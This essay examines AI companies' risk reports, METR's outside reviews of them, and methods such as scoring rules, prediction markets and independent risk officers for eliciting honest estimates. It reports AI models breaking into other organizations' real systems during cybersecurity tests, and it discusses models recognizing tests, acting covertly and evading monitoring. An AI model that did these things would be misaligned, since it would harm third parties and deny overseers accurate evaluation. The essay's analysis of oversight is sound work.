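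METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that a model had not crossed a danger threshold (METR, 2025). But it acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. In a severe critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) grants that METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services. METR does accept free use of their models.

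In February 2026 Anthropic published two more reports. One covered the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again let its technical staff and some outside reviewers read the text redacted from the public version. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that METR had a version with five passages the public did not see, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. The other report covered several kinds of catastrophe. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out one appendix entirely, including its title, so readers can't tell what it was about or judge whether its absence matters.

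Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition was 186 pages long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included comments on the misalignment assessment from a new kind of reviewer, Claude itself. Claude may catch weak arguments that Anthropic's staff miss, but its approval is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve it.

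### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It therefore did not shade this rating down, since it chose the higher of two ratings it considered defensible.

Its list of limitations helps explain the caution. Anthropic said it might be underestimating how well its models could act covertly and how often they recognized tests. It also said that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and that some misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find than expected.

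The worry that models may recognize tests is especially serious because it could weaken several parts of Anthropic's argument at once. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment. It reached this judgment by combining four arguments, each of which supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This is reasonable if the arguments fail for different reasons.

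Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned. Aligned models always pass a certain test, and misaligned ones pass it a quarter of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 5.9%

If it passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance falls to about 1.5%. But if a model that can see through one test can see through both, the second pass adds no information and the chance stays at 5.9%.

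Anthropic also retroactively worsened its assessment for chemical and biological weapons of known types after discovering that some of its filters had been off for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The earlier rating had been too favourable, but the people who wrote it had not shaded it, because they did not know about the lapse. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

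### Why METR agreed with the ratings

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's ratings while criticizing the arguments for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, the danger that AI takes over developing technology, including AI itself. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", partly because of a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was too small, and its questions too crude, to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

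A small survey can easily miss a minority view. If 14% of all staff thought a model could do a researcher's job, there would still be about a 5% chance that 20 randomly chosen employees would all say it could not. Counting a blank answer as a "no" makes the model look weaker and the risk smaller, but a single mistake of this kind could well be an accident.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic then drafted changes to the report, which METR also reviewed.

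In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR. They used only the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, and its feedback led to only minor changes in wording and method. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

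Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters because two people can agree on a rating and disagree about everything behind it. Suppose a company puts the chance of misalignment at 1%, the harm it could do at 100 on some scale, and the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards at 10%. A reviewer puts the same three terms at 10%, 2 and 50%. The expected harm is the same:

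company: 0.01 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.1

reviewer: 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The reviewer's estimate had matched the company's only because the reviewer thought the models were weak. Once the reviewer accepts the company's view of how much harm the models can do, the reviewer's estimate rises to 5, which is 50 times the company's.

Examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the redactions, since the examples could help someone evade the monitoring. It also let METR tell the public that the examples had lowered the reviewers' confidence in the monitoring, which it would hardly have done if it had redacted them to make the monitoring look better.

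### Two versions of one estimate

On November 5 METR published two more documents, a review of the August report's section on automated research and a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

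Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Whether the speed-up is slightly above or below twofold therefore matters a good deal.

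Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

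Of all the public evidence about AI companies, this comes closest to a documented case of shading. The two accounts cover the same company, quantity and date, and the public got the more comfortable one. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it was not a misstatement, but it left out how uncertain the company was. If the central estimate had been 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, the chance that the true figure was above two would have been about 37%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that somewhat, but a reader told "not yet" would probably have guessed a much smaller chance.

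The comparison doesn't show why Anthropic left out the doubt. It may have wanted to avoid saying that it could have crossed its own threshold, or it may have thought an exact figure would help competitors. The omission is also fairly mild, and Anthropic gave the private version to a reviewer knowing that the reviewer would publish its conclusions.

METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An index of test scores put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one for Anthropic alone, and at 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic had told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who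 works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public text that the company had already met it.

Readers can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

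Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was hinting that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

### How Anthropic counted its incidents

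A risk estimate depends partly on how often things have already gone wrong, and a company can miscount without meaning to. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House, later published a letter asking whether Anthropic could "now affirm that these three incidents are the only ones".

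Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. METR's involvement therefore helped correct the count of incidents before METR had read any of the files. Nobody had noticed the January incident when Anthropic assessed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in February, or when METR reviewed that assessment in March, so neither could have taken it into account.

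Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The four might also have been easier to find than any that remain, since earlier searches had found them.

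The count of four leaves out a separate case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. This could count as one more incident or as nine.

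Rates are even easier to misread than counts. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 transcripts come to about one in 47,000, while the British test's nine runs in 43 come to about one in five. The British institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's transcripts were those in which it thought Claude could have got online, and in many of them it may not have. A company that wanted to sound reassuring could quote the smaller rate without saying anything false.

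### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 than a company whose failure stays internal, because Hugging Face could have disclosed it first. The break-in surprised OpenAI's officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

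METR investigated the models' behavior and published its findings on August 26. A month earlier, it had set out what questions such an investigation should answer, how much access it might need and how to share the results. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident, according to METR's *Updates*. He also described patterns across the industry, so the Senate had more than OpenAI's account to rely on.

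OpenAI's leaders presumably did not expect one of their tests to end in a break-in at another company. If so, any estimate of that risk they gave beforehand was probably too low but sincere. An investigator checking whether they shaded the estimate would need to see what their staff had told them before July.

### What other developers publish

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish safety frameworks, but a framework doesn't have to include an estimate of how much risk the company's current models pose. If a company publishes only its framework, outsiders can't see when its risk rating rises from "very low" to "low".

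Google and Meta also took part, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. METR wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing one by the companies. It tested internal models and surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about their use of AI, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

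This arrangement avoids a weakness of reviewing a company's own report, where the company chooses the questions. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline. METR's report covered four companies that had agreed to take part, and xAI was not among them.

### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

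Anthropic gave a six-person METR team company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and it can't veto their published analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to the older terms, could not look around for themselves. Reviewers who can are better placed to find what a risk report left out.

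OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. OpenAI bases each group's access on what its assessment needs, whereas an employee can often follow a surprising lead into another part of the company.

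Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

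This rule is sensible, since employees can be mistaken and outsiders can misunderstand them. But a leader may express a private view of a risk only in conversation. If a researcher told Apollo that an executive privately put a risk at 20% and publicly called it low, Apollo might have no other way to establish the private estimate. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

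### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

SE Gyges argued in September that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is badly misleading. Supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and its staff know the company can ask them to leave if they are difficult.

Gyges also thinks METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR grew out of a group that received funding from the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He was one of the four people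 who wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

These ties don't show that METR has softened anything, and some of its later conduct suggests it hasn't. After Gyges wrote, METR called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate and revealed that the company had redacted most of the best evidence on acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have moved it toward a more alarming conclusion. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in May, October and November, which could be because the ratings were right or because METR is friendly to the company.

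METR's size is a simpler problem. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. The eleven-week study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly six months of one person's work. In August METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which could pay for many more reviewers but won't give it any legal power over the companies.

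### Whether to publish the evidence itself

Reviewers' ties would matter less if everyone could see the evidence they reviewed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the science is young and most claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She says investigators should instead form hypotheses about the risk and gather evidence on them, as scientists do.

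Cotra gives three reasons for making that evidence public. Companies would learn in detail what their competitors do about safety, which they can rarely share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less than employees do from moving fast, could join the debate. People could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR's Hugging Face report is roughly what she has in mind. METR described its methods at length but did not release its code or the instructions it gave to AI models. Cotra wrote that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

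Six weeks later METR had to publish its study of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that details of how AI speeds up research could help other developers speed up too. This is a serious objection to Cotra's proposal, since publishing those details might increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment, and Gyges argues that it shouldn't. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Lawmakers could then check whether the redactions hide trade secrets or a more worrying estimate, without needing Anthropic's permission or giving the details to its competitors.

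## Methods for getting honest numbers out of an organization

If staff shade the estimates in a company's documents, a reviewer can read every document and still be misled. Other industries have tried several ways to make staff's original estimates more honest, and AI companies could copy most of them.

### Scoring forecasts

A company can grade its forecasters by comparing their predictions with what happened. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance scores 0.8² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't.

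Suppose a researcher believes there is a 20% chance of a serious incident next quarter. If they report 20%, their expected score is

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

If they report a more comfortable 5%, it is

0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825

For someone who believes p and reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second term is zero only if they report what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

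The reward for honesty is weak, though. Four times out of five there is no incident, and the researcher who reported 5% gets the better score. Over ten such forecasts, a researcher who always shaded from 20% to 5% would have about a 38% chance of beating an honest colleague with the same beliefs. Over a hundred forecasts, the chance falls to about 3%. A company needs many forecasts from each person before it can tell who is shading.

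The score also has to matter more to the researcher than the boss's approval. Suppose each percentage point the researcher takes off the estimate earns approval worth as much to them as 0.003 points of score. The researcher then does best by reporting 5%, even though the scoring rule is proper.

Nobody can usefully score forecasts of human extinction, because anyone alive to calculate the scores would find that the lowest forecast had done best. Catastrophes that leave survivors raise a similar problem because they are so rare. If a researcher believes the risk is 1% a year but reports 0.01%, their expected score gets worse by only about 0.0001, and they would wait a century on average for an event that exposed them. A company that paid bonuses based on such scores would in practice reward low estimates.

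AI companies could instead score forecasts of events that happen more often. Before cybersecurity tests, staff could forecast whether a model will get into another organization's real systems, as four Anthropic models did. They could also forecast whether the next model will cross a threshold in the company's safety framework, or whether METR will disagree with a risk rating.

Someone other than the forecasters has to judge whether the forecasts came true. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth, so a researcher who forecast "three or fewer" would have scored well until the fourth was found in August. A company could also change whether a forecast counts as correct by moving its thresholds afterwards.

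Campos and colleagues recommend connecting such events to a catastrophe by breaking each route to disaster into steps and estimating each step separately. One of their examples uses a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and then revise their own. The experts would judge which hacking task a model must be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Staff could then forecast whether the next model will complete that task, and the company could score the forecasts within months. But skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting what criminals will do with the model.

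### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders' combined estimate of the event's probability is roughly 30%. Employees who expect a project to fail can sell contracts that pay if it succeeds, which lowers the price without anyone having to give the boss bad news in person.

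*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. (The published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls Koch "Firm X".) At Google, 1,465 people traded between 2005 and 2007, many of them on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. They used play money, which Google exchanged for tickets in a prize draw worth $10,000 a quarter. Ford's employees forecast weekly car sales and which new features would appeal to focus groups. Koch chose 58 people to forecast events outside the company, such as commodity prices, and 57 took part.

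Ford's experts already made official sales forecasts. The market's mean squared error, the same kind of measure as the Brier score, was 25% lower than theirs. But the comparison covered only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

Google and Koch had no official forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets with estimates that in-house experts had made when they helped set up the markets. The markets' error was 27% lower than the experts' at Google and 8% to 9% lower at Koch. These differences were statistically significant, but the experts may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecasters. Cowgill had also helped create Google's markets when he worked there.

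#### Optimism at Google

Employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) looked at questions with two possible answers, such as whether a project would finish on time. Traders priced the answer that was better for Google at an average of 46%, but it came true only about 20% of the time.

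The bias was strongest for deadlines, which employees could influence, and forecasts of demand for Google's products showed no clear bias. Koch's traders showed almost no bias, perhaps because they were predicting outside events instead of their own work. This is discouraging for AI companies, whose staff would mostly forecast the behavior of models and safeguards that they or their colleagues had built.

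New employees were more optimistic than others. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken the company's goals for forecasts. People working on a project and their friends also traded optimistically on it, because they believed in it or wanted to impress management. Other well-informed employees made money by betting against them, which made prices more accurate. By the end of the period the bias had essentially disappeared.

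Optimism also rose with Google's share price. When the shares went up 2% in a day, contracts on good outcomes traded three to four percentage points higher than usual the next day. The effect was gone a day later, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to employees' mood rather than a real change in the projects' prospects. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its researchers' moods may depend partly on the share price too. The company could check by comparing the risk estimates researchers make just after large rises with those they make just after large falls.

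#### How leaders respond

One Google executive took a bad forecast well. For six quarters in a row, Google had missed its goal of hiring a senior leader for a new team, as traders had expected. The executive told a company-wide meeting about this and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google changed its plans for the team and made the hire that quarter.

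But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they were not allowed to name, became a famous debacle. They suggest that the managers may already have known about the problems and not wanted other staff to find out. Managers may also think that optimistic employees work harder, and economists have modelled this reason for reassuring them.

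Prediction markets can also create legal trouble. If prices show that an important project is about to fail, employees have inside information, and the company may have to stop them trading its shares or tell investors early. Google avoided this by not running markets on the subjects that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A publicly traded AI company would have the same reason to avoid a market on whether its next model will fail a safety test, even though its leaders most need answers to that sort of question.

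A prediction market on extinction would be no more informative than a company's share price, because nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if everyone dies.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a formal way of taking Kahneman's outside view. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its forecast, and uses the spread of those errors to adjust the new forecast. Flyvbjerg reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005.

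*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) collected cost data on 355 rail projects for the British government. On average they went 30% over their estimates, and 80% of them went over by 60% or less. A planner willing to accept a one in five chance of going over budget should therefore add 60% to the estimate for a new railway.

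The British Treasury gives officials standard adjustments to use if they have no better data. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* adds up to 51% to the estimated cost of an unusual building, such as a specialist hospital. The largest adjustment, up to 200% on cost and 54% on schedule, is for equipment and development projects, which include software and "leading edge" work.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells public bodies to adjust their estimates using their own past forecasting errors where they can, and to use standard figures only if they have no such record. Officials start with the upper standard figure for overruns and reduce it as they deal with the usual causes, such as incapable contractors or a poor business case. In the Treasury's example, a hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million goes into the plan at £151 million. Once its planners have dealt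 with about a quarter of the causes, the figure falls to £139 million. Someone independent should verify the evidence before anyone reduces the adjustment.

These adjustments correct a low estimate whether the forecaster was lying or sincerely optimistic, because they depend only on the size of past errors. But a liar who knows the adjustment can cancel it out. A promoter who wants the hospital to appear in the plan at £100 million can submit £66 million and let the Treasury add 51%. The deception would eventually increase the average error and therefore the adjustment, but by then the hospital would have been built.

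Oxford Global Projects reviewed studies of the method and concluded that it was more accurate than conventional forecasting, especially early in a project. One study covered 420 buildings in Turkey, while two others covered only nine or ten offshore wind farms each. The reviewers had an interest in the result, since their database grew out of Flyvbjerg's. They also said that the method works better than others only if there are enough past projects similar to the new one, and they considered 20 to 30 enough to be useful.

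Their figures for IT projects show why an AI company shouldn't correct only for its typical error. Among 5,303 projects, the median cost overrun was zero, but the average was 42% because a minority had very large overruns. A company that corrected for the median error would leave its estimates unchanged. The Treasury likewise warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often exclude rare, extreme outcomes.

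#### Choosing a reference class for AI

Nobody has 20 or 30 cases of a technology like advanced AI to compare it with. One possible reference class is past releases of AI models, none of which has caused a global catastrophe. But a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Past models were also less capable than future ones will be.

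Another possible reference class is powerful new technologies in general. None has wiped out humanity, but we couldn't have observed one that had. Someone who expects AI to become much more capable than people might look instead at what happened to other species when humans arrived, which would give a much higher estimate of the risk. There are reasonable arguments for each class, so a leader can get the number they want by choosing the class that produces it. A company could limit this by having an outsider choose the class before anyone works out the result.

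Smaller claims are easier to correct using past results. Suppose a company's staff forecast 10 security incidents over the past two years and there were 25. The company would follow the Treasury's approach by multiplying its next forecast by 2.5. It would have no particular reason to multiply its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by the same amount, because the errors in that estimate may have different causes.

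### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then uses these to look for ways to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a 2007 article. Because everyone is supposed to find faults, no one looks disloyal for mentioning one. A premortem might have helped someone like Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wrote a protest about the Columbia images but never sent it.

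Klein based his case partly on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people think of more reasons for an event, though not necessarily better ones, when they treat it as certain to have happened. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who simply criticized it or listed its pros and cons.

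Losing confidence makes an estimate more accurate only if the person was overconfident. Neither study tested whether people then gave better probabilities. A premortem at an AI company would therefore be more useful for finding dangers the risk assessors had missed than for estimating how likely those dangers are. It would be of little use if managers held it after setting the release date.

### Staff surveys

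A survey can reach employees who would never raise a concern with their manager, but they may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially in a small team. A method called randomized response doesn't require that trust. Each employee secretly flips a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads or truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it.

The company can still work out the overall result. Suppose it asks whether staff have ever softened a risk estimate for a manager, and 60% answer "yes". About 50% would have said yes because of the coin, and the other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have softened an estimate. This method is less precise than a direct question that everyone answered honestly. With 100 employees, the standard error is about 10 percentage points instead of 4. A 2005 review by Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders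 and colleagues found that randomized response generally got more truthful answers to sensitive questions than direct questioning.

The surveys AI companies have published are mostly about what their models can do. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools, and reported that none thought it could. METR considered this survey too small and too crude. METR's own survey of staff at four companies was about how they used AI. No AI company seems to have published an anonymous survey of how likely its staff think a catastrophe is, or whether they feel free to say what they think.

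Leaders can also ignore a survey. An internal Boeing survey found signs of undue pressure on its safety staff two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the estimator

A company can also give the job of estimating risk to someone who doesn't gain from a low number. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's shuttle program paid for the safety staff who oversaw it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the program's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy", so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the people they were checking. One manager held four overlapping safety roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

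The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to grant exceptions to them. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly so that the shuttle program could not cut its budget. The power to define anomalies mattered because the program had come to treat foam strikes as a routine maintenance issue.

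The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed to organizations that already separated safety from schedules and costs. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years. When nobody offers a minority opinion, its managers have to examine the question critically themselves. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

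This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The Air Force may have used more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch. The board also chose organizations with good safety records, so it could not show how many others had independent safety staff and failed anyway.

Independence is also hard to maintain. In February 2026, 23 years after the Columbia accident, NASA reported that its safety advisory panel still listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel's first principle was "assured independence from cost and schedule pressure", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

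#### Risk officers in banks

Many large banks had chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis, but some of those officers had little power. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer to another job in 2007, the year before it collapsed. A court-appointed examiner later found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded or raised its own risk limits. The British bank HBOS, which needed a rescue in 2008, had dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2004. He later told Parliament he had warned that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS said it had let him go as part of a reorganization, and accountants it hired did not support his claims.

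Researchers have also compared banks by how much power their risk officers had. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) rated large American banks on measures such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. In a 2012 study, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Cautious banks may have been more willing to give their risk officers power, so neither study proves that the officers caused the better results.

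#### Risk officers in AI companies

At OpenAI, the head of preparedness leads the assessment of catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release a model, with advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule them. The company appoints and pays the head of preparedness and can move this person to another job, as it did with Aleksander Madry in July 2024. When it advertised the post in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus shares. The shares give the head of preparedness a stake in the company's success, so paying this person entirely in cash would remove one reason to shade risk estimates.

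In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its responsible scaling officer, in charge of carrying out its safety framework. Kaplan is a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so other executives would find him harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary employee. But he also helps lead the research whose risks the framework covers, and he owns shares in the company. In the terms the Columbia board used, he has plenty of authority but isn't independent of the program.

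METR appoints and pays its six staff at Anthropic, and only METR can dismiss them. But they can't stop a release, and Anthropic could end their access.

Anthropic could combine some of the advantages of both arrangements by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint a risk officer and set their pay. The officer would work inside the company for a long fixed term and hold no shares, and executives who wanted a lower number could not dismiss them for refusing to give one. But the officer would still depend on those executives' staff for information, and so could honestly report an estimate that someone else had already lowered.

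## What protects people who report that an estimate is wrong

A risk officer who relies on information from others needs them to speak up when someone has lowered an estimate. An employee who speaks up may lose their job, their shares and their friends at work, while most of the benefit goes to people they will never meet.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped organize the "Right to Warn" letter, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

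These terms could distort what outsiders heard even if OpenAI never enforced them. They gave departing employees a large financial reason to keep quiet about their worries but left them free to praise the company. Outsiders didn't know about the agreements, so they couldn't tell that a former employee's silence might be weak evidence that the employee had no concerns.

In May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known its paperwork allowed this. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading closely, so the signature doesn't prove he lied. OpenAI dropped the terms that month and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included similar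 promises, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

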